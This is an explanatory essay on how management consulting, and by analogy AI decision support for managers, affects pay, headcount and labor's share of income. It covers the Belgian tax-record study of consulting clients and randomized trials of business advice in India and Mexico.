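# What management consulting shows about AI decision support and labor's share of income

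## Labor's share and how advice to managers can change it

Labor's share is the part of a firm's or country's income that goes to workers. Owners of capital get the rest as profit, interest and rent. Labor's share has fallen in the United States and many other countries over recent decades, and economists disagree about why. They have blamed cheaper machines, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms. Another possible cause is how managers run firms, which depends partly on the advice they take.

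Management consultants sell advice to managers. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, put the market at several hundred billion dollars. They surveyed 37 current and former consultants, who named organizational redesign (59%), growth strategy (56%) and cost reduction (41%) among the most common reasons clients hire consultants. AI decision support is software that recommends choices to managers, who may accept or reject them. Like consulting, it affects workers through managers' decisions. By contrast, AI that does the work itself, such as a system that answers customers' calls, takes over tasks that a firm would otherwise pay workers to do.

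### Pay divided by value added

Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Labor's share is total pay divided by value added, the standard definition and the one that Harrison (2024), in *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share*, applies to firm records from five countries. Divide both amounts by the number of workers and the share becomes a ratio of two averages:

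labor's share = average pay ÷ value added per worker

For small changes, a simple rule follows:

% change in labor's share ≈ % change in average pay − % change in value added per worker

A firm with 100 workers, value added of $10 million and pay of $60,000 each has a labor share of 60%. If a reorganization lifts value added per worker by 10%, to $110,000, and the firm raises pay by 5%, to $63,000, every worker earns more but labor's share falls to 57.3%. That is a fall of 4.5%, or 2.7 percentage points, compared with the 5% the rule gives. The rule becomes less accurate as the changes get bigger. Economists use the term pass-through for the part of a productivity gain that reaches wages. Here it is one half, and only full pass-through would have kept the share at 60%.

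Headcount cancels out of the formula, but layoffs can still lower labor's share. If the same firm lays off ten people and keeps value added at $10 million, value added per worker rises to about $111,000 and the share falls to 54%, though nobody has taken a pay cut. If the ten were among the lower-paid, average pay also rises, even if nobody who stayed got a raise. A rise in average pay after a restructuring is therefore weak evidence that individual workers gained.

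The consultant's fee also raises the client's labor share slightly before the advice has had any effect. The fee is a purchase from another firm, so it lowers the client's value added in the year the client pays it.

### The US figures

The latest official figure for labor's share of income in the United States is 53.0%, for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5. A lower figure from the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) is still in circulation, but revised national accounts released on September 30 have made it out of date. The cost and price indexes in the November release imply about 53.4% for that quarter. The third-quarter figure is also preliminary, and the bureau is due to revise it on December 8.

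The same release contains a real example of pay rising while labor's share falls. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 4.5%. Output per hour rose 2.1% and the prices firms received for that output rose 4.1%, so value added per hour, in dollars, grew by a little over 6%. By the rule, labor's share fell about 1.7% (1.6% by the bureau's index numbers). Hourly pay still rose 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, so workers could buy slightly more with an hour's pay.

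The size of the drop in labor's share depends on the starting point. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a fall from a high of 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, based on figures from before the autumn revision. Most of the drop is recent. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a share that hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century, began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, steadied in the 2010s and lost another 1.6 points after the pandemic.

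The level also depends on the definition, so comparisons only make sense within one series. The bureau's headline series covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy, and leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. To estimate how much of self-employed people's income is pay for work, the bureau assumes that proprietors earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Commerce Department data, which measure pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, give 49.6% for the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

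### Changes inside firms and shifts between them

The national labor share is the average of firms' labor shares, weighted by each firm's value added. It can fall because firms pay workers a smaller part of what they produce, or because business moves from firms with high labor shares to firms with low ones, which is the reallocation effect. In an economy of two equally large firms with labor shares of 70% and 40%, the national share is 55%. If the second firm grows until it produces 70% of the total, the national share falls to 49%, even though neither firm's own share has changed.

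*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect large, successful firms to have low labor shares. In its model, a firm's labor share equals labor's weight in production divided by the markup, the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit. With a weight of 0.7, a firm that sells at cost pays workers 70% of value added, and a firm that charges 40% above cost pays them 50%. The most productive firms tend to have the highest markups, so anything that shifts customers to them lowers the national labor share.

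Autor and colleagues tested this on US census records. In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16.07 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. The decline at the average surviving firm accounts for 2.93 points of that, and reallocation among survivors accounts for 13.15. Firms that closed lowered the share by 5.14 points, because they tended to have high shares, and new firms raised it by 5.15. When benefits are included, the average survivor's contribution shrinks to 0.24 points.

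These numbers are not quite enough to conclude that hardly any firm cut its labor share. The first component is a simple average, so a workshop counts as much as a car maker. The second captures any change in the relationship between firm size and labor share, including a cut in labor share at a very large firm. Suppose one firm among a hundred produces 30% of value added and lowers its labor share by ten points. The national share falls by three points, but the simple average falls by only 0.1, and the method counts the other 2.9 as reallocation. This matters a good deal for consulting because Bijnens and colleagues find that the use of consultants is sharply concentrated among the largest firms.

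The New York Fed staff made a similar split across fourteen broad sectors instead of firms, and found that the falls in labor's share in 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024 came entirely from changes within industries. That is compatible with the census results, because a shift of sales from one retailer to another counts as a change within retail. The pattern also varies by country. In Harrison's records for 1995 to 2019, the average firm's share fell in France and rose in Sweden. In Germany, the decline is larger when she weights firms by size, which is a sign of reallocation.

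### When a falling share goes with rising wages

Pay rose while labor's share fell in both the invented firm and the US data. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) make the stronger claim that the falling share is part of the reason wages rose. They start from the identity that the average wage equals labor's share times output per hour, so a lower share directly reduces the wage. But if the share fell because a new technology let capital do more, output per hour rises, which can raise the wage by more than the lower share reduces it.

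They prove that the share at which the wage peaks depends only on the amount of capital per worker. At the peak, a 1% lower share comes with 1% more output per hour, so the two effects cancel. When the share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the wage. They then fit a standard production function to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries and conclude that the share is above that level in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share goes with a 2.4% rise in wages, and they attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, taken together, the share rose slightly after 1995, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

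The proof assumes a competitive economy and constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Interpreting the data also requires assuming that the change in labor's share comes from innovation or capital accumulation. Accumulation lowers the share only if firms can easily substitute capital for labor, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 elsewhere, so the argument depends on innovation.

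I would not lean on the 2.4 either.

The formula for the effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of measurement. The logarithm is a large positive number when capital is measured in dollars, but it would be negative in thousands of dollars. The effect would then change sign if the other estimates stayed the same.

Autor and Kausik's result fails if labor's share falls because firms extract rents or use market power. In that case they expect wages to fall too, since no gain in output makes up for the loss. They add that even a fall in labor's share that raises the average wage may lower pay in some sectors, and may widen inequality because few people own much capital. The effect of management advice on workers therefore depends largely on whether it makes the firm more productive or only changes who gets the money.

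### Three views of what consultants do

Bijnens and colleagues sort the literature on consulting into three views, which can all be true at once, even of a single project.

In the first view, consultants transfer knowledge by bringing practices the client would not have adopted alone, which raises value added per worker. The firm may then need fewer people for the same output, or it may win customers and hire.

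The second view is that consultants lend legitimacy to decisions managers already want to make, often painful ones such as closing a plant. An outside report reduces resistance, but the effects on workers come from the decision itself. If the managers would have gone ahead anyway, the advice changed only the amount of conflict, and a researcher who compares clients with other firms may wrongly blame the consultants for the layoffs.

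The third view is that consultants help managers shift rents from workers to shareholders or to the managers themselves. Rents are the income a firm earns beyond what is needed to keep its workers and capital in place. Many firms share them with their workers, who then earn more than they would elsewhere. In Harrison's model, workers and owners bargain over the rents, and pay depends on revenue per worker, on what each side could earn elsewhere and on what it would cost each side to leave. Advice that made it cheaper for the owners to relocate would therefore lower pay even if output stayed the same.

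| View | Average pay | Headcount | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge transfer | Rises if workers get part of the gain | Can fall or rise | Steady with full pass-through, otherwise falls |
| Legitimacy | Depends on the decision | Falls if the decision is a layoff | Falls if output holds up and pay does not catch up |
| Rent shifting | Falls | No clear prediction | Falls |

Bijnens and colleagues state only some of these predictions. They expect higher productivity and signs of restructuring if consultants transfer knowledge, and lower wages and a lower labor share if consultants shift rents. The other predictions follow from the arithmetic.

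Labor's share can fall whether advice transfers knowledge or shifts rents away from workers, so a fall alone doesn't show which happened. Bijnens and colleagues cite earlier estimates of pass-through of about 0.1, meaning that a 10% gain in productivity would raise pay by 1%. Advice that produced such a gain would therefore lower labor's share by roughly 9%, even if it only transferred useful knowledge. Pay is the better test, because rent shifting gives a reason to expect lower pay and knowledge transfer doesn't.

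Experts are split over these views. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 70 academics in the summer of 2025, and 64% agreed with the legitimacy view, about half with the productivity view and 45% with the rent-shifting view. Among the consultants surveyed, the figures were 52%, 79% and 10%. The survey accompanied a study of Belgian records, which give little support to the rent-shifting view. Pay rose at firms that hired consultants, and labor's share did not measurably fall.

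## Pay and headcount at Belgian firms that hired consultants

Economists long had little systematic evidence on what happened to workers at firms that hired consultants. Large consultancies are typically private partnerships that keep their client lists secret, and clients rarely announce hiring one. Bijnens and colleagues overcame this secrecy by using Belgian tax records for 2002 to 2023.

### Finding the clients in tax records

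Belgian firms that charge value-added tax must send the tax authority a yearly list of their business customers in Belgium, with the total they invoiced to each one. The reporting threshold is only €250, and firms risk a fine for late filing or errors. The National Bank of Belgium combines the lists into a record of how much each firm sold to every other firm.

The record shows how much firms were billed but not for what, so Bijnens and colleagues identified consulting by the seller. They picked ten large strategy consultancies from industry rankings and directories and traced them to 42 Belgian tax numbers, including those of foreign branches registered in Belgium. They counted any firm billed under one of those numbers as a client. Consultancies usually bill every month and collect payment in about two months, so the year of the invoice is a good guide to the year of the work.

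They left out the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which earn most of their money from audits and tax advice. The tax records don't show whether an invoice from Deloitte was for an audit or a reorganization. The comparison firms never bought from the ten consultancies, but some may have bought strategy advice from Deloitte or a small local consultancy, or had consultants on their own staff. If that advice works in much the same way, the comparison understates the effect of consulting.

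Data on payroll, value added and profit come from the annual accounts that Belgian companies file. Larger companies must add a "social balance sheet", which includes dismissals and the number of managers. All of these data are totals for a firm in a given year, with no information on individual workers. The sample excludes banks, government bodies and firms that are mostly state-owned, such as the railway.

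### Who hires consultants

Only 918 of about 287,000 firms bought anything from the ten consultancies in those 22 years. The median client had 90 full-time workers and paid them €85,000 each, while the median firm that never bought had between two and three workers and paid them €38,000 each. The chance of hiring a consultancy is close to zero across most of the size range and rises steeply among the largest firms.

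Clients also sell more per worker, but Bijnens and colleagues found that the firms with the lowest and highest total factor productivity were the most likely to hire consultants. Total factor productivity measures output against all of a firm's inputs, including labor, capital and purchases. Firms with the lowest and highest profit margins were also the most likely to hire consultants. Firms with less debt hired them more often, as did firms whose revenue and headcount had grown over the previous four years.

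In a year with any consulting, the median client spent about €328,000, or 1% of its payroll. In the paper's introduction, €328,000 is the mean and €245,000 the median, but the body text and figures reverse the two labels. The €245,000 comes from averaging the logarithms of spending, which gives the biggest bills less weight, so the ordinary mean must have been higher. More than 70% of engagements ended within a year.

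### Building a comparison group

A firm had a "consulting event" in the first year in which it spent at least €50,000 on the ten consultancies and at least three times its annual average over the previous three years. For example, a firm that had averaged €40,000 a year had to spend at least €120,000. The definition covered 313 firms, with a median of 226 workers. Bijnens and colleagues needed data for the four years before each event and the four years after, so they used only events between 2006 and 2019. Dropping firms without all nine years of data left 296.

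They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at these firms with the change at similar firms that did not hire consultants:

effect = (clients' average after − clients' average before) − (comparison firms' average after − comparison firms' average before)

Clients were already growing faster than other firms, so randomly chosen firms would make a poor comparison. An algorithm instead weighted the non-clients so that their weighted average followed the same path as the clients in the four years before the event. Suppose pay had been rising by 2% a year at the clients, 1% at one non-client and 3% at another. Weighting the two non-clients equally gives the same 2%. If pay then rises by 3% a year at the clients and still by 2% in the weighted average, the method attributes the extra percentage point a year to the event. The method compares only changes, so the two groups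 can start from different levels.

The algorithm did this separately for each event year within five broad sectors. Going by the paper's formula, it also did this separately for each outcome, so the comparison group for pay may differ from the one for value added. This is one reason the estimates do not add up exactly.

"After" means the event year and the next four years. An effect of 3.6% "over five years" therefore means that the outcome was 3.6% higher on average during that period. It is neither a growth rate nor the effect at the end of the period.

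Clients' consulting bills rose by €638,000, or 3.4% of payroll, in the event year. The next year the increase was about half as large, and fewer than 40% of the clients were still buying consulting. Any change that lasted five years would have to come mainly from what the clients did differently after most of the consultants had left.

### Changes over the next five years

The table lists the estimates that Bijnens and colleagues report with standard errors. The last column adds a 95% confidence interval for each, calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

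| Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% (1.8) | +0.1 to +7.1 |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% (2.4) | +1.1 to +10.5 |
| Total factor productivity | +0.6% (1.3) | −1.9 to +3.1 |
| Average pay | +2.7% (0.6) | +1.5 to +3.9 |
| Employment | −2.4% (2.3) | −6.9 to +2.1 |
| Revenue | +1.3% (3.6) | −5.8 to +8.4 |
| Payroll as a share of revenue | −0.6 points (0.6) | −1.8 to +0.6 |
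| Operating profit as a share of revenue | −0.7 points (0.5) | −1.7 to +0.3 |
| Managers' share of the workforce | +0.3 points (0.2) | −0.1 to +0.7 |
| Temp-agency workers' share of hours | −0.6 points (0.2) | −1.0 to −0.2 |

The effect on average pay has the strongest statistical support. The effect on value added per worker is barely significant at the usual threshold, and the effect on employment is not significant. At a client with 226 workers earning €89,000 each, roughly the median for these firms, the estimates imply about five fewer jobs and about €2,400 more a year for the average remaining worker. Total payroll would rise only about 0.3%, because average pay would be 2.7% higher and employment 2.4% lower.

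Both effects built up gradually. Pay leveled off toward the end of the period.

Clients dismissed slightly more people than the comparison firms did, but total departures did not change, and clients did not close more sites. They bought more services from other firms, even excluding the consulting, and used fewer temp-agency hours. Temps do not count in a firm's headcount, so the employment figure may slightly understate the loss of work.

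Bijnens and colleagues take the fall in temp hours as evidence against the idea that consultants push firms to outsource, at least through temp agencies. But the firms also bought more services, which could include outsourced work such as cleaning or IT support. The accounts do not show which services these were.

Profitability did not clearly change, and the estimated effect on profit margin is slightly negative. Pay rose, and there is no sign that owners gained at workers' expense.

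### What this implies for labor's share

With pay 2.7% higher and value added per worker 3.6% higher, the labor share would be about 0.9% lower. A firm that paid workers 60% of value added would then pay them 59.5%.

This estimate is an inference from two averages, not a result that Bijnens and colleagues report, and it is too small for their data to distinguish from zero. If the errors in the two averages were independent, the 95% range would run from a fall of 4.6% to a rise of 2.8%, so the firm that started at 60% could end up between 57.2% and 61.7%. The errors are probably correlated because both averages come from the same clients, but even a perfect correlation would leave zero well inside the range.

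The paper's direct estimates also show no detectable fall in payroll's share of value added or revenue. The estimate for value added appears only in a plot, without a printed number. For revenue, the paper reports a fall of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. That fall is consistent with the paper's estimates for revenue and pay. Revenue per worker rose 5.8% and pay rose 2.7%, which implies that payroll's share of revenue fell by about 3.1%. Median pay at these firms was about 18% of median revenue per worker, and 3.1% of 18% is about 0.6 percentage points.

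The study detected no fall in labor's share, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. If workers had received only a tenth of the productivity gain, as earlier estimates of pass-through suggest, labor's share would have fallen by about 3%, from 60% to 58.1%, which is still inside the estimated range. The evidence against such a fall is that pay rose by more than this would imply, since a tenth of the 3.6% productivity gain would have raised pay by less than 0.4%.

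The consultants' fees also make the measured fall in labor's share smaller. Over the five years, clients' extra spending on consultants averaged 1.2% of payroll, or 0.7% of value added at a firm with a labor share of 60%. Value added is calculated after subtracting these fees. Without them, value added per worker would have risen by about 4.3% and labor's share would have fallen by 1.6%, to 59.0%. This fall is also small compared with the uncertainty. But most of the fees stop after a year or two while the productivity gain continues, so the measured share should move toward 59.0% if nothing else changes.

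### Raises or a different mix of workers

Taken at face value, the two averages mean that workers received three quarters of the productivity gain, several times the usual estimate. Bijnens and colleagues offer another explanation, that the mix of workers at client firms may have changed. A firm that replaces clerks with engineers raises both average pay and value added per worker, so labor's share can stay the same even if nobody gets a raise.

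The fall in headcount alone could not have raised average pay this much. If the 2.4% of workers who left had earned half the firm's average, their departure would have raised average pay by 1.2%. Replacing workers can raise it more. If a firm replaced one worker in twenty, and each new hire earned more than their predecessor by half the firm's average salary, average pay would rise by 2.5%. Normal turnover over five years gives a firm plenty of chances to do that.

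The available workforce data give this explanation only weak support. Managers' share of the workforce rose by 0.3 percentage points, which would add only about 0.6% to average pay even if managers earned three times as much as everyone else. The paper's text describes a shift from blue-collar to white-collar workers, but its printed estimates show the white-collar share falling by 0.3 points and the blue-collar share rising by 0.1, neither significantly different from zero. If the mix of workers did change, it must have changed mostly within these broad groups, for instance toward more senior staff or scarcer skills.

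Higher pay for top executives is an unlikely explanation, because Belgian companies typically pay executives as independent contractors, through personal management companies, and that pay is not part of the payroll. For the same reason, the test of rent shifting could miss money that executives took from shareholders. That money would appear in the accounts as higher purchases of services and lower profit, and the estimates are equally compatible with this and with ordinary purchases.

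Princeton SPIA's *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025), a summary from Jäger's own university, goes too far in concluding that consulting can make companies more efficient "without hurting workers". Average pay covers only people who still work at the firm, and the records do not show what dismissed workers earned afterward. Bijnens and colleagues are more careful, saying they cannot rule out harm to some workers and leaving effects on different skill groups to later research.

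### Did the consultants cause the changes?

Consultants were not randomly assigned to these firms. A board that appoints a new chief executive may hire a consultancy in the same year, and the new executive might have reorganized the firm anyway. Bijnens and colleagues could not observe changes in top management, so their estimates may include the effect of new executives. There is separate evidence that business-trained chief executives change how firms pay their workers. The estimates may also include layoffs that managers had already decided on before they sought a consultant's report to justify them.

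Researchers who use difference-in-differences normally check that the two groups moved in parallel before the event. If they did, it is more plausible that they would have stayed parallel without it. This check isn't available in the Belgian study because the algorithm set the weights to make the earlier paths parallel. Those paths would have looked just as parallel if the clients had been about to grow quickly for some other reason.

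For the same reason, the study cannot show whether firms hire consultants after an unusually bad year. A firm that does so may recover without help, and its recovery would then look like an effect of the consulting. When Bijnens and colleagues left some of the earlier years out of the matching, they saw signs of this kind of selection in some outcomes. They say a good comparison group would be firms that consultancies turned away for reasons unrelated to performance. Half of the consultants they surveyed named a conflict of interest with an existing client as a reason for declining work, but there are no systematic records of which firms were turned away.

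The main estimates also exclude 17 of the 313 firms because they lack data for all nine years. If any of those 17 closed, their workers probably lost more than anyone in the sample. A simpler comparison suggested that clients were more likely than other firms to survive, but the authors warn that this difference may also reflect which firms become clients.

Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix the effects of consulting with the effects of who hires consultants and when. In the July 2025 abstract, they described the findings as "validating" the view that consulting raises productivity, but in the text dated August 5 they used the more cautious phrase "more consistent with". The main estimates are the same in both. As of May 2026, the study had appeared only as a working paper.

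A cautious reading is that average pay rose at firms that hired consultants, compared with firms that had been on a similar path. This is good evidence against the claim that consultants usually come in to cut pay, but weaker evidence that they raise it. Belgium's wage-setting rules may also have made pay cuts difficult, whatever the consultants recommended.

### Which firms gained most

Bijnens and colleagues also split the clients into halves by revenue, revenue per worker, total factor productivity or profit margin in the year before the event, and built a new comparison group for each half. Productivity rose more in the half that was smaller, less productive or less profitable. The median client in this sample had revenue of €129 million, so the smaller clients were not necessarily small firms. The estimated effect on revenue is negative in the larger half, which suggests that those firms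 reorganized and shrank somewhat.

Weak firms often improve on their own after a bad year, which would produce the same pattern. One check for this is to sort the firms by their performance four years before the event instead of one. Doing so gave very similar results.

Pay rose by about the same amount in every group, so the average is unlikely to hide a set of clients where consultants brought large pay cuts. The paper does not discuss what this implies for labor's share. If pay rises equally everywhere but value added per worker rises more at weak firms, labor's share falls more at those firms, or rises less. Workers at the firms that benefited most from the advice seem to have received the smallest share of the gain.

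The Belgian study provides little evidence about the national labor share. Large firms matter most for that share, but the study's averages count every client equally, regardless of size. Large clients had smaller productivity gains and similar pay rises, so their labor shares may have held steady or even gone up. The study does not estimate labor's share for the separate groups, or measure whether clients took business from firms with higher labor shares.

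### What academics and consultants predicted

Before publishing, Bijnens and colleagues asked academics and consultants to forecast the results. They wrote to 305 academics and kept 70 responses after dropping three from people who had already seen some findings. They found the 37 consultants through Princeton's alumni network and their own contacts, so this group is not a representative sample of the industry.

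| Outcome | Academics' average forecast | Consultants' average forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per worker | +3.5% | +10% | +5.8% |
| Revenue | +4.6% | +15% | +1.3% |
| Total factor productivity | +2.2% | +13% | +0.6% |
| Average pay | +0.5% | +2.4% | +2.7% |
| Employment | −1% | just under +1% | −2.4% |
| Dismissal rate | +4% | +0.7% | small rise |

The consultants were much too optimistic about revenue and total factor productivity. But their forecast for pay was very close, while the academics' forecast was below the whole 95% range. The consultants were also closer than the academics on dismissals.

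The two groups' forecasts fit poorly with their opinions. Only 10% of the consultants held the rent-shifting view, compared with 45% of the academics, yet the consultants expected revenue per worker to rise by 10% and pay by 2.4%. That implies a fall of 7 or 8% in payroll's share of revenue. The academics' forecasts imply a fall of 3%, almost exactly the same as the fall implied by the Belgian averages. Perhaps the consultants did not think workers lose when they get a smaller share of a larger total.

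The question's wording may explain some of the disagreement, since it combined cost-cutting with rent shifting. A respondent who believed only that consultants cut costs might well have agreed. Cost reduction is the most common measure of success in the surveyed consultants' contracts, at 39%, compared with 26% for revenue growth. The Belgian results contradict the claim about rents much more clearly than the claim about costs. Pay did not fall, but clients dismissed more people and probably employed slightly fewer.

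### Evidence from other settings

There seems to be no comparable study of pay and labor's share for any other country. Randomized trials in India and Mexico found larger productivity gains than in Belgium, but at different kinds of firms.

Klein (2011), in *Why Do Firms Hire Management Consultants?*, describes an earlier study by Donald Bergh and Patrick Gibbons, which found that share prices rose when companies announced that they had hired consultants, and rose more for companies that were already doing well. In Belgium, by contrast, productivity gains were larger at weak firms. Both findings can hold if investors treat the announcement as a sign of confidence from a healthy company, regardless of how useful the advice turns out to be. Companies also choose which engagements to announce, and they have little reason to publicize those that reveal they are in trouble.

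Research on English public hospitals is less favorable to consultants. Warwick Business School describes a sample of 120 hospital trusts that spent an average of about £1.2 million each per year on consultants over four years. Trusts that spent more were less efficient, and the University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* adds that the spending had no significant effect on patients' ratings of their experience. In follow-up work, Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi found that a trust's past spending on consultants strongly predicted its later spending, even where performance had not improved. They also found that outsourcing and the private financing of hospital buildings were worse for efficiency when trusts used consultants' advice. In Belgium, by contrast, most clients had stopped using consultants within a year.

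These studies measured efficiency, so they do not show what happened to hospital workers' pay. They also have the same problem of cause and effect. In a reply included in CMA Australia's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*, the head of the consultants' trade association objected that trusts in financial trouble are more likely to seek outside advice, which would make consultants look harmful even if they helped. The objection is reasonable, but selection can also make consultants look better than they are. Belgian firms tended to hire them after several years of growth, and if the matching did not fully account for that, part of the rise in pay would have happened anyway.

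## Trials of business advice from human consultants and from AI

The Belgian estimates may include the effects of whatever led firms to hire consultants. A randomized trial avoids this problem because researchers draw lots to decide which of the firms that want advice will get it. A firm that is about to grow, or has just appointed a new chief executive, is then equally likely to end up in either group. Any later difference between the groups comes from the advice or from chance.

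Trials of business advice include few firms, so chance has a larger effect on their results. Most also take place in developing countries, often among firms much smaller than a strategy consultancy's usual clients. They are good evidence on whether advice can change a firm, but weak evidence on how much it changes a large European employer.

Firms can turn the advice down. Those that accept it may be better run or have more cash, so comparing only them with the control group could make these advantages look like effects of the advice. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing all the firms that were offered advice with all those that were not. The measured effect is then smaller than the effect on firms that accepted, because it includes those that declined. If half the firms accept and the advice raises their output by 10%, the measured effect is 5%.

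### Indian textile plants

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. This setting is closer to the Belgian one than those of other trials. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), who ran their own trial in Mexico, report in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* that the Indian firms averaged about 270 workers and that a major international consultancy advised them. The Indian trial covered only 20 plants.

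Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, because the plants made better cloth, worked more efficiently and held less inventory. Within three years the firms that got advice had also opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had lacked information about the recommended practices, and that badly managed firms had survived competition because better ones had too little management time to expand. These results strongly support the view that consultants transfer knowledge.

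The main results do not include pay, headcount or labor's share. New plants probably meant new jobs, but it is unclear how the gains were divided. If value added per worker also rose by 17% and pay stayed the same, labor's share would have fallen by 14.5%. If workers received a tenth of the gain, it would have fallen by about 13%.

For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the trial. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because managers had left or directors had too little time. But the plants still used far more of these practices than the control plants did, which makes it more plausible that Belgian firms kept changing after their consultants left. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm but few to other firms, so competitors gained little from the advice.

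### Small firms in Mexico

The Mexican trial has better data on workers. The state of Puebla advertised subsidized consulting, and 432 firms signed up, with an average of 14 full-time employees. Bruhn and colleagues randomly chose 150 to get an offer. Consultants from nine local consulting firms were to spend four hours a week with each client. The program was planned for two years but ended after one because of problems with government funding. The full price was $11,856 for the year, of which clients paid between 10% and 30%. Only 80 of the 150 firms accepted, and most of the others said they could no longer afford even the reduced fee.

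The state wanted to create jobs, so it asked the consultants to find out what was keeping each firm from growing, suggest solutions and help carry them out. Bruhn and colleagues studied eight of the clients in detail. Six worked on a mission statement, five on accounting and four on sales and advertising. Only one worked on reducing costs, by negotiating with suppliers. The trial therefore tested advice about growth and cannot show how cost-cutting advice affects workers.

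Soon after the year ended, productivity (sales compared with what a firm's workforce and assets would predict) was higher by about a fifth of the standard deviation across firms. The estimated increase is about 28%, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 66%. Neither sales nor headcount had clearly changed.

The program ran from March 2008 to February 2009, during the financial crisis. Among control firms that felt the crisis, 26% laid off staff or cut back on hiring, and 9% lowered salaries. Firms with an offer were about five percentage points more likely to lay off staff or cut back on hiring and three points less likely to lower salaries, but both differences could easily be due to chance. They were also eight points less likely to cut production, a statistically significant difference.

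Bruhn and colleagues tracked longer-run outcomes using social security records, which contained 253 of the firms. The table shows averages of the yearly figures they report. Pay per worker is the wage bill divided by the number of workers.

| | Offered advice, 2005–06 | Offered advice, 2010–14 | Control, 2005–06 | Control, 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered workers per firm | 6.2 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
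| Daily wage bill per firm | $106 | $281 | $137 | $187 |
| Daily pay per worker | $17.05 | $19.93 | $17.11 | $18.46 |

Compared with the control group, firms offered consulting gained 5.8 workers, or 57%, and their daily wage bill rose by $125. Bruhn and colleagues report the wage bill increase as 72%, relative to the control group's average over all seven years of data. The increase is 67% relative to the average for 2010 to 2014, the period they use for headcount.

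The wage bill grew faster than headcount, so pay per worker also rose. It rose by 17% among firms with an offer and 8% in the control group. By 2014, the gap in pay between the two groups had shrunk to about 3%. As in Belgium, a change in the mix of workers could explain a gap of this size.

The job figures are much less certain than they look. For privacy reasons, the social security agency released only averages and standard deviations for the two groups. The main estimate therefore uses 14 averages, two for each year, and does not account for how much individual firms differed. In a simple comparison of the two groups in any single year, the difference in headcount is not statistically significant.

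One firm may account for most of the extra jobs. Among firms offered consulting, the standard deviation of headcount rose from 12 in 2006 to 90 in 2013, when the average was only 16.7. For 89 firms to have that average and that much spread, at least one must have had about 500 workers or more. In 2006, none can have had more than 126. Without the largest firm, the 2013 average would have been at most 11.2, close to the control group's 10.0, although the control group had started out larger. Bruhn and colleagues acknowledge that outliers may have affected the wage bill and that they could not check this.

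Some of the new jobs may also have existed before but gone unregistered. Many Mexican firms do not register all their workers, and advice on bookkeeping may have led some firms to register more of them. Bruhn and colleagues think this would have raised the recorded headcount immediately, but the gap in headcount appeared only from 2011.

Labor's share is unknown here too, because the social security records do not include sales or value added, and too few firms answered a second survey in 2014. If the wage bill really rose by 67%, value added would have had to rise by more than that for labor's share to fall.

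Advice to small firms does not always help. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial in which one-on-one consulting for even smaller businesses did harm at first and had no lasting effect.

### Public advice centers in California

Kaplan and Raimondi (2026), in *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services*, studied a network of publicly funded centers in Northern California that advise small businesses. They used changes in clients' distance from an adviser as centers opened, closed and moved, rather than assigning advice at random.

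Kaplan and Raimondi first estimated how distance affects the time clients spend with advisers. When a center was 20 miles farther away, a client used 0.15 fewer hours a year, compared with a median of two hours. They then tested whether revenue and employment were higher where this estimate predicted more hours. Most clients had reported their revenue and employment only once, so this test compares averages for firms in the same industry, county and year.

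Each extra hour of advice raised revenue by 3.6–5.2% and employment by 1.6–2.9%. These percentages are large because the firms are tiny. The median client has annual revenue of $18,200 and 1.5 employees, so an extra hour adds $655–$946 in revenue and at most 0.043 of a job. An hour of an adviser's time costs about $231.

An ordinary comparison of hours with results showed no clear relationship, so the finding depends on the distance method, which has two weaknesses. First, a client whose center moves may also get a different adviser, whose quality could change the results even if the hours stayed the same. Second, judging by the paper's equations, the predicted hours seem to include each client's usual number of hours. Only 2,865 of about 88,700 clients ever had a center open, close or move. For the rest, differences in predicted hours may mainly reflect how keen owners were on advice, which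 the method is supposed to remove.

Kaplan and Raimondi did not measure pay. In a footnote, they divide the extra revenue by the extra employment and call the result, $37,120, an implied annual wage. This figure would equal the wage only if workers received all of the extra revenue, leaving none for suppliers or the owner. In their main estimates, revenue rose by 5.1% per hour of advice and employment by 1.7%, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.3%. Payroll's share of revenue fell unless pay per worker rose by at least as much.

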